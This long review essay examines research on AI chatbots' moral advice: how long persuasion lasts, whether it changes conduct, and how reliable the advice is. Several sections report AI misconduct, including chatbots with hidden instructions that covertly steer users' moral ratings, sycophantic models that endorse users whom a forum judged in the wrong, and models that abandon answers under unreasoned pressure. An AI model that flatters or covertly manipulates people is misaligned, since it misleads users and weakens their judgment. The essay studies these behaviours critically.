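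Hills's idea that people who understand a reason can apply it to a similar case suggests a more direct test. Researchers could advise participants that the seller should keep the promise because the uncle is relying on it. They could then say that the uncle bought another laptop last week and ask what the seller should do now, without giving further advice. People who had weighed the reason should become more willing to sell online, while people who had only taken the chatbot's word would have no particular reason to change their answer. A comparison group that received no advice would show how many people could work this out on their own.

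## Whether the influence lasts and reaches conduct

Most of the experiments described so far recorded a judgment within minutes of one short piece of advice. But if the laptop seller changes their mind about the promise and changes it back by the weekend, the advice may never affect the uncle. Researchers have begun to use longer conversations, follow-up surveys and real money to test whether AI advice has lasting effects and changes what people do.

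### Twenty dilemmas with a one-sided chatbot

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, with about two and a half exchanges per dilemma, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

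The researchers scored the answers with a method called process dissociation. Someone who refuses to smother a crying baby to save a cellar full of people may feel strongly that killing is wrong, or may simply not care much about the people in the cellar. A single answer cannot separate these. The method therefore uses two kinds of case. In ten of the dilemmas, the harmful act produces the best outcome, so a utilitarian would accept it and a deontologist would reject it. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both would reject it. Two scores come from how often a person rejects the harm in each kind of case:

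U (utilitarian inclination) = rejection rate when rejecting gives the best outcome − rejection rate when it does not

D (deontological inclination) = rejection rate when rejecting does not give the best outcome ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects 80% of the harms when rejection gives the best outcome and 50% when it does not. U is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and D is 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.71. Under the formulas' assumptions, this person chooses by outcome 30% of the time. In the remaining 70%, they follow a rule against harm 71% of the time, which produces the 50% of harms they reject even when rejection does not give the best outcome. Somebody who always chooses the best outcome has a U of 1, so calculating D would mean dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five such people across their two studies.

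The D score cannot distinguish a stronger commitment to moral rules from a general reluctance to say yes. If a person becomes more inclined to say no to everything, with rejection rates of 95% and 65%, their U is still 0.30, but their D rises to 0.93.

Each chatbot raised the score it was designed to raise. The table gives the averages in standardised units, where 1 is roughly the spread between people:

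| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. People who had talked to the deontological chatbot kept about 72% of their initial shift, and those who had talked to the utilitarian one kept about 81%. Only the deontological score fell significantly, so Lyu and colleagues conclude that utilitarian shifts last better. But the scores fell by similar amounts (0.23 and 0.16), so the evidence that one shift lasts better than the other is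 weak.

These are large effects for a single session, and most of each shift was still there two weeks later. It is less clear what lasted, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and some may have repeated answers they remembered. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this, and they describe the change as "deep internalization". New dilemmas would have tested this claim better, since a person whose moral outlook had changed should also judge unfamiliar cases differently. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 did not finish all three stages, and those who disliked arguing with a chatbot may have been the most likely to leave.

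### From dilemmas to policies

In their second study, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the shifts would affect views on subjects the chatbots had not mentioned. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots or to judge them alone. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with each of 11 proposed policies and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty, a near-total ban on private guns, and torture in the interrogation of terrorists.

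The chatbots again shifted people's scores, this time compared with a group that had no chatbot. According to the researchers' mediation analysis, the rise in deontological inclination lowered agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The rise in utilitarian inclination had no clear effect on either measure for any policy. Lyu and colleagues had expected this. People who care more about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy will lead to, whereas people who worry about taking part in wrongdoing may be wary of endorsing any controversial change.

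The evidence that the chatbot changed people's politics is only indirect. Each estimate multiplies the chatbot's effect on people's deontological scores by the association between those scores and views on a policy. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the first number but not the second, because people with higher scores may dislike a policy for other reasons. The article itself reports only these indirect effects, not whether people who had talked to the deontological chatbot were less favourable to the policies overall. The overall effect could differ because the same chatbot also lowered their utilitarian scores.

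It is also odd that one change in outlook would turn people against both abortion rights and the death penalty. The researchers' explanation about wariness could account for this, but so could the weakness in the scoring method. If the chatbot made some people more inclined to say no, or if some people say no to most things anyway, they would reject more harms, get higher deontological scores and rate all 11 policies lower. Including some policies that only preserved existing law would have helped distinguish these explanations.

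### Steering ratings towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting effects from much shorter conversations. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot had hidden instructions to change the rating for four of the acts, and for the other four it discussed a harmless topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

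| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts were still present after two weeks and had grown slightly. But the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. A person who usually thinks the manager's behaviour deserves about a 7 might give it an 8 on a bad day, and their next rating will probably be lower whether or not they have talked to a chatbot.

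Averaging the ratings from the neutral conversations does not solve this problem, because high ratings that drift down cancel out low ratings that drift up. The researchers' overall index of persuasion has the same defect. It counts any movement towards the middle as persuasion for the steered acts, but it records only whether ratings rose or fell for the neutral acts, so opposite movements cancel.

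Teng and colleagues recognised the risk and compared steered ratings with neutral ones that had started on the same side of the scale. The immediate effect remained significant for both strictness (p = 0.008) and leniency, though only narrowly for leniency (p = 0.045). The neutral ratings had barely changed five minutes after the first rating, perhaps because people remembered the number they had just given.

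The test of whether the effect lasted was weaker. By the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen significantly (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean would predict once people had forgotten their first answers. The steered ratings had not fallen significantly further. This means that the neutral ratings were catching up and the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking, though Teng and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the persuasion lasted. To show how much of the difference remained, they would have needed to compare the total change from first rating to follow-up in steered and neutral ratings that started equally high, which they do not report. The shift towards strictness was larger and may have lasted better, but the test of this included only about 20 people and was inconclusive.

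Participants found the steering and neutral chatbots about equally convincing (p = 0.43) and equally likeable (p = 0.12). These ratings do not establish the researchers' conclusion that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, because someone can notice that a chatbot is defending the manager and still find it no more convincing than the neutral one. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been more informative.

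Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. The steering chatbot modestly affected these ratings at first (p = 0.026), but the effect was gone two weeks later on the overall measure. Even when participants answered two questions about the same manager one after the other, a shift in one judgment only partly carried over to the other.

### Months later, and after opposite advice

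In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed participants for much longer than two weeks, although they studied political persuasion, not moral advice. Recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, argued for British policy positions in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. In September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of the participants rated the same positions again.

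The AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, or about 14% of the original effect. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. If effects on moral views fade at a similar rate, the large effects that Lyu and colleagues found after two weeks are weak evidence about the following year. However, these participants had only one or a few conversations, in a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may talk to an AI many times, and that nobody yet knows whether repetition would sustain or increase the effects.

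*Robots in the moral loop* studied people who knew their advisor much better. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with a "mission assistant" in a simulated command centre, on tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then considered a hypothetical war with five options, which ranged from one where all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live, with about 6 million deaths, to one where all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live, with about 4 million deaths.

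After the cadets had chosen, their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. These proportions are almost identical, but with groups this small, the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction. The same assistant then gave the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 ended with their original answers.

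The researchers call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after going along with an advisor. The cadets may instead have followed whichever advice came last. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they started, and only one finished less protective, which suggests that the second recommendation did more than let them return to their own views. A group that received no second recommendation would have shown how many cadets return to their own views without one.

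Cadets with a robot advisor often dismissed it as a source of moral advice. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Another thought it was useful for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets with a human advisor did not question his capacity for moral reasoning, although one called him an idiot. Few cadets in either group, never more than 8% of responses, said they were just doing what the assistant told them. The researchers conclude that the cadets were not obeying blindly. This may be true, but the experiments by Krügel and colleagues suggest that people are poor at recognising how much advice has influenced them.

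Although the setting was realistic, no cadet had to give an order, and their answers affected no one. The study therefore shows how military trainees judge a terrible hypothetical choice after long experience with an advisor, but not how they would act.

### Lying for money

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) gave 1,817 participants a real opportunity to lie for money. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result. A reported one was worth £0.50 and a reported six £3, although the researchers paid only a randomly chosen tenth of participants. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest reports would average about 3.5, so the researchers could measure how much a group lied by how far its average exceeded that.

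Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people had written some of the advice, and GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, had written the rest after training on human examples. Some participants knew who or what had written their advice. Others knew only that there was an even chance of either. These are the results for people who did not know the source, alongside the group that read no advice:

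| Advice | Average reported roll | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| Honest, from a human | 3.92 | 19% |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| Dishonest, from a human | 4.58 | 39% |

Participants lied somewhat without any encouragement. Advice to lie made them lie considerably more, while advice to be honest had no clear effect. It did not matter whether a human or an AI had written the advice, or whether participants were told which. After dishonest AI advice, the average report was 4.61 when participants knew that an AI had written the advice and 4.59 when they did not. Disclosure may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but this result is a problem for policies that rely on it to protect people from bad advice.

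The experiment does not rule out that honest AI advice reduced lying. The group without advice exceeded the honest average by only 0.48, so there was much less lying to prevent than to encourage. Given the margin of error, honest advice could have eliminated more than half of that excess without the experiment detecting it. The contrast with dishonest advice is still large, and Wolff found a similar one in everyday dilemmas, where selfish AI advice changed about twice as many decisions as altruistic advice.

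Leib and colleagues suggest that dishonest advice gives people a justification for something they were already tempted to do. Among people who knew the source of their advice, those who read dishonest advice rated lying as more justifiable (41 against 28 out of 100), more common and more appropriate than those who read honest advice. Their average rating for justifiability was still below the middle of the scale, so they had not become convinced that lying was right. The laptop seller might likewise take the extra $100 on a chatbot's advice while still feeling that the uncle deserved better.

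Lying about a die roll for a few pounds is a minor temptation, though the researchers cite evidence that people who lie in this task are also more likely to travel without a ticket and to miss work without a reason. Current models write much better arguments than GPT-J, the older model used here, which might make dishonest advice more effective, but they may also be less likely to encourage lying.

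### Giving money away

Recent experiments with charitable donations have produced conflicting results. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who had talked to ChatGPT-5.5 did not give significantly less of the £97 prize than people without an advisor. But the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from £10 less to £1 more, and £10 is about a third of the average donation, so it is too early to conclude that the conversations had no effect on conduct.

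The AI may have had little influence because it adapted its advice to the person asking. Advice close to what someone already planned will not change much, however trustworthy they find the advisor. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it allocated all £97 to charity all 20 times, but the sums it suggested in conversations averaged only about £37. The amount people planned to give before the conversation also strongly predicted what they finally gave.

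An AI with instructions to persuade had a much larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to persuade them by explaining what donations achieve. Others talked to professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years, and a third group had an unrelated conversation. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations.

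This shows that an AI can make people more generous with real money. It also makes it unlikely that selfish advice always influences conduct more than unselfish advice, as the die-rolling experiment might suggest. But these people had not asked for advice, and the AI was not meant to help them decide. A chatbot that helps the laptop seller think through the decision is more like the advisor in the lottery experiment. In another recent study with real incentives, which Maier and colleagues attribute to Babin and Chauhan (2026), people preferred human advice in economic games and behaved more generously after it than after AI advice. The effect on conduct therefore seems to depend a good deal on what the advisor is meant to do and on what is at stake.

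### How well a judgment predicts an act

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical dilemmas are artificial, but they cite earlier research, including an experiment by Dickinson and Masclet (2019), as evidence that people's answers can reflect real decisions. Such a link would help to predict who behaves badly, but it would not show that changing somebody's answer changes their behaviour. Sellers who think promises are binding may keep more promises than sellers who don't, yet persuading a doubtful seller that promises are binding might have no effect on who gets the laptop.

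*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) directly compared changes in attitudes and behaviour. AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants said how much they supported the petition, and could then sign it on a separate website with their name and email address. The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

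The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. There is too little data to conclude that attitudes and actions are unrelated. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is even wider for the eight strategies. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

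Other results in the same paper make it more likely that the effects on attitudes and on signing are really separate. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting them to sign the petition. Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the increase in signing came mainly from those who already had.

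In the die-rolling experiment, among people who received the same advice and had similar views about how common and appropriate lying was, those who considered lying completely justifiable reported rolls about 0.7 higher than those who considered it completely unjustifiable. The difference is modest, but luck affects die rolls so much that even a strong link between opinion and conduct would be hard to see. Participants gave their opinions after reporting their rolls, so some who had lied may have called lying justifiable to excuse themselves.

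People can also judge someone's conduct differently without treating that person differently. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examined how people treat someone who acts selfishly after receiving advice. According to Maier and colleagues' summary, the source of the advice affected how responsible the selfish person seemed, but not how much others would pay to punish them. Myers and Everett's finding that people blame someone more for following an AI therefore may not mean they would treat that person more harshly.

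A change in a hypothetical judgment is thus a poor guide to how much behaviour will change. The experiments with dilemmas could overstate a chatbot's practical influence, because people can say they would keep a promise without giving anything up. They could also understate it, because a chatbot can get people to act on a view they already hold. One of the better strategies for getting signatures was to have people plan when and how they would act. If the laptop seller already believes in keeping the promise but is tempted by the $300, a chatbot may do more to get the laptop to the uncle by asking when the seller will drop it off than by explaining why promises matter.

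## How reliable the moral advice of AI models is

Whether it is wise to defer to a chatbot depends partly on how good its advice is. There is no agreed set of correct answers to moral questions, but researchers can still test a model in several ways. They can reword a question, or add irrelevant pressure such as a remark about what most people think, and see whether the advice stays the same. They can also compare the model's answers with judgments people reach after careful thought. Where thoughtful people disagree, researchers can check whether the model covers the reasonable views fairly.

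A model can pass one of these consistency tests and still give bad advice. For example, a chatbot that told every seller to take the highest offer would be perfectly consistent. Failures are more informative because they reveal errors even when the right answers are unknown. If a chatbot answers no to both "Should I keep my promise to my uncle?" and "Should I break my promise to my uncle?", one of the replies must be wrong, provided the question has a right answer. A model that contradicts itself like this on 20% of pairs must therefore be wrong in at least 10% of its answers.

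ChatGPT would have failed a test of consistency in December 2022, when it gave contradictory answers to the trolley problem. High blind ratings can't show that a model is consistent, because raters usually see only one of its answers to each question.

### Rewording the question

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2023 and 2024. In the first of its four studies, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on an employer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

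That could reflect a considered preference for caution. The next two studies therefore varied the wording, so that the same choice sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant doing nothing, and sometimes called for a yes and sometimes for a no. Some of the cases came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The main figures come from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*:

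| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant acting | About half the time | About half the time |
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant doing nothing | About half the time | 99.25% |
| Gap between "yes" and "no" answers | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model |

The first two rows show omission bias, a preference for the option that involves doing nothing. If the uncle is due to collect the laptop tonight, a model with this bias might tell the seller to let him have it. If they have not arranged anything yet, the model might advise against doing so. The last row shows a bias towards the word "no", which people barely share. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o did not have this bias.

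The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot, training it further to give answers people would like, had both biases. The version without this training had neither, and nor did one that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the chatbot training introduced the biases. The study tested only one family of models, but the explanation is plausible, because someone who rates a single answer cannot see that the model would have said the opposite if the user had phrased the question differently.

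In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models in October 2026. In one of their 218 cases, a driver has hit a deer, and it is lying in the road in pain. In one version, a friend will put it down only if the driver asks. In the other, the friend will put it down unless the driver stops him. A model that answers no to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?" has chosen inaction both times, but the deer is put down only in the second version.

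| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

GPT-4o was the most consistent of the five models, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3 are newer. But in each of three families of open models, the larger version was less likely than the smaller one to choose inaction twice. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% for the smaller version and 11% for the larger.

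These cases were unusually hard. Lee and colleagues started with 657 and kept those on which an AI model gave conflicting answers when it took the roles of five schools of moral philosophy. On a random selection from all 657, the five models in the table said no to both versions only 7.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.6% on the hard cases. The models also had to answer yes or no without explaining themselves. When the researchers let eight other models, most of them small, reason first, the share of cases where they said no to both versions fell from 30% to 14%. But the share where they said yes to both rose from 6% to 14%, which offset part of the improvement.

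Answering no to both questions is not always a mistake. A driver who thinks the decision belongs to the friend, who knows how to do it humanely, could refuse both to give the order and to interfere. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* objects more broadly that biases like these are often useful rules of thumb, and that choosing which ones to remove from a model is itself an ethical decision. This is a reasonable defence of some omission bias, but it is hard to see how it could excuse an answer that depends on whether the user wrote "keep" or "break".

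Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers shifted when the labels on the options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about how closely models agree with people on moral questions do not hold up, because the layout of the questions had affected the answers.

### Giving way to pressure

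A good advisor should change its mind when given a reason and otherwise mostly keep its view. Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested this on nine models, including GPT-4o, in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. Each model answered 2,000 moral and 1,000 factual questions by choosing between two options. It then saw the same questions again with a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents favoured one option.

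Kim and Flanigan counted how often a model dropped a right answer when the note opposed it, and how often it dropped a wrong one. For the moral questions, "right" meant matching the labels in ETHICS, a standard set of moral questions. These are the results for the most strongly worded notes:

| Model and questions | Dropped a "right" answer | Dropped a "wrong" answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, moral | 13.1% | 15.3% |
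| GPT-4o mini, moral | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moral | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, moral | 36.0% | 39.7% |
| Average of all nine, moral | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Average of all nine, factual | 31.8% | 40.2% |

On factual questions, the models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, which suggests some ability to distinguish them. On moral questions, they gave up right and wrong answers equally often. Kim and Flanigan call this "directional blindness" and think models lack a stable moral standard for checking what they are told.

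The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the models' moral answers matched the labels only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, which is what guessing would achieve. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, its "right" and "wrong" answers differ only by chance, and a note that contradicts the model will change both at the same rate, however good the model's moral judgment is. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, which is suspiciously low for a model whose moral explanations people tend to agree with. The paper's counts also imply that even when at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer, they matched the labels only about 51% of the time. The models may have shared a bias, such as picking the first option, or the researchers may have introduced an error when they converted the questions.

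GPT-4o mini abandoned about two thirds of its moral answers because of one sentence that contained no argument. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering increased how often they gave way on average, and GPT-4o's rate of dropping "right" answers rose from 13% to 34%. Telling the models to ignore outside opinion cut the average to about 16%, but made them equally reluctant to drop "wrong" answers. Following the experts can be reasonable, and the study had no human comparison. It also tested a note pasted above a question, which differs from a user who argues back over several messages.

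### Siding with the user

In real conversations, the pressure on a model usually comes from the user, who would often like to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models took the user's side. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, were of the same generation as GPT-4o. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it endorsed what the user had done, even if it contradicted what the user said. Someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear "You did what's right for you."

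| Prompts | People who endorsed the action | Models that endorsed it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 48% more than people |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the forum judged in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | Not given | 47% |

The 48% in the first row appears to be in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. In one of the Reddit posts, a user had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park, according to The Decoder.

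The figures for general advice and harmful acts include only replies that clearly took a side, typically fewer than a third of all replies. The Reddit figure also needs care, because Cheng and colleagues chose posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster. The human rate was therefore zero by design, and any independent judge would have sided with some of the posters. To separate flattery from ordinary disagreement, we would also need to know how often the models sided against posters whom the forum had cleared. The general requests for advice avoid this problem, and the models were still much more approving than people.

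Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans tested what this approval does to users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit conflicts, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an approving reply than after a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7:

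| Experiment | Conviction of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or machine-like style (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. One possible reason is that the approving replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants may not have considered it.

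Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They had more trust in the approving chatbot's competence and morals, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". This is the problem with judging an advisor by how often it agrees with you. This preference for approval also gives companies a reason to leave the flattery in. Participants trusted the same reply less when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but it affected their judgment just as much.

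Every participant received either approval or criticism, so the experiments can't show how much of each gap came from flattery and how much from the critical replies making people more contrite. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Cheng and colleagues explain in the paper's 2025 preprint that they asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. The approving chatbot may therefore sometimes have been right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong.

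Later models may flatter less, as the ratings of GPT-5 and GPT-4o in *When AI Gives Advice* suggest.

### Leaving out religion

An answer can be consistent and independent and still omit a view that matters to the person asking. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, looked for such omissions in 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in any of the tests described here. The researchers, who work mainly at religious universities in the United States, asked 150 questions that did not mention religion, on subjects such as grief, infidelity and whether friends may lie to each other. On average, only about 8% of answers referred to any religion, religious practice or religious leader.

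For comparison, 1,125 American adults rated how far they would expect an answer to each question to mention religion. Axios gives the results by topic:

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

The method accounts for part of the gap. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. They also asked people what they would expect to hear in a conversation between two ordinary people, not what they would want from a chatbot, and the typical rating was only "maybe". Another AI model did the scoring and may have been too strict, since one reply that the paper presents as free of religion suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

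The paper also argues that models bring up religion when answering abstract questions but neglect it when answering practical ones, such as how to cope with grief. The figures above do not fit this claim very well, since models mentioned religion most often in answers about grief.

Leaving religion out may often be appropriate. One of the 150 questions was "How old is the universe?", and the paper faults GPT-5.4 for answering 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation stories. Most users would probably be happy with that answer. On personal questions, an unprompted suggestion to pray could feel like preaching, and believers can ask for a religious perspective if they want one. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* points out that the study did not test whether mentioning religion improves advice. Mentioning it could make the advice worse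 if the model gets the religion wrong. *JaleesBench* (2026) cites a test of Islamic law in which the best model was correct only 68% of the time.

Wingate and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest that a model could mention religion as one possible resource, or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective, without raising it in every answer. This seems sensible for a question about forgiving a spouse. Someone who wants a religious answer may not think to ask for one, and a person who defers to a purely secular answer unknowingly adopts a view about which considerations matter.

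Related research by the same group raises a more serious worry about fairness. When users asked about converting from one religion to another, every model's answers favoured some faiths over others. They generally favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The Wild Hunt reports that this bias was weakest in models from Anthropic and Meta and strongest in Grok. Favouring one church over another cannot be defended as neutrality, as silence about religion sometimes can.

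### Evidence in the models' favour

In the first study by Cheung and colleagues, the models gave more altruistic answers than people to nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought. Advice that favors other people's interests could help someone who is tempted by an extra $100. But the researchers later found that models were far more altruistic than people only when altruism meant doing nothing, which suggests that some of the altruism in the first study may have been omission bias, a preference for inaction over action.

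Models also do not apply a single moral theory to every dilemma. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 dilemmas that Iranian participants had answered in earlier studies, ranging from the footbridge case to keeping the money in a lost wallet. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some and deontological answers to others, depending on the details, as people tend to do. Twelve cases are too few to show how closely the models' judgments match those of any group of people, and Oh and Demberg's warning about layout also applies to this kind of comparison.

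Agreement with common opinion is easier to show on simpler questions, such as those on which Aharoni's participants agreed more with GPT-4 than with the students. Even on the hard cases in *OMIT the Action*, each of the five models in the table kept to the same outcome more than 70% of the time.

Some of these tests also use a demanding human standard. Cheng and colleagues took their human answers from professional columnists and people who wrote popular Reddit replies, who can be blunt because they have no friendship to protect. The laptop seller is more likely to ask a sister, who may take the seller's side as readily as a chatbot would. If so, the chatbot's flattery is a reason to distrust its approval, but not to trust the sister's more.

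## What widespread reliance could do to collective moral reasoning

Bad moral advice from a relative may harm one person, but a popular chatbot can give the same bad advice to everyone who asks. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users by 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). At that scale, advice that improves each person's judgment could still make a society worse at moral questions, because everyone would make the same mistakes.

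### A worked example of shared error

Suppose 101 people vote on a moral question that has two possible answers, one of them right. Each person gets such questions right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least 51 people make a mistake on the same question.

Now give the group an advisor that is right 80% of the time. Some people follow it completely and the rest judge for themselves:

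| People who follow the advisor | How often the average person is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 11 | 62% | 95% |
| 21 | 64% | 86% |
| 31 | 66% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

Each additional follower raises the average person's accuracy but makes the majority vote less accurate. In a group of 101 people with 11 followers, when the advisor is wrong, 51 of the other 90 people must be right to outvote the followers. On average 54 are, so they usually succeed. With 31 followers, 51 of the other 70 must be right, but on average only 42 are. The group then does no better than its advisor, although more than two thirds of its members never consulted it.

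In a very large group, the majority is almost always right even when the advisor is wrong, as long as fewer than one person in six follows it. Once more than one in six do, the majority is right only when the advisor is.

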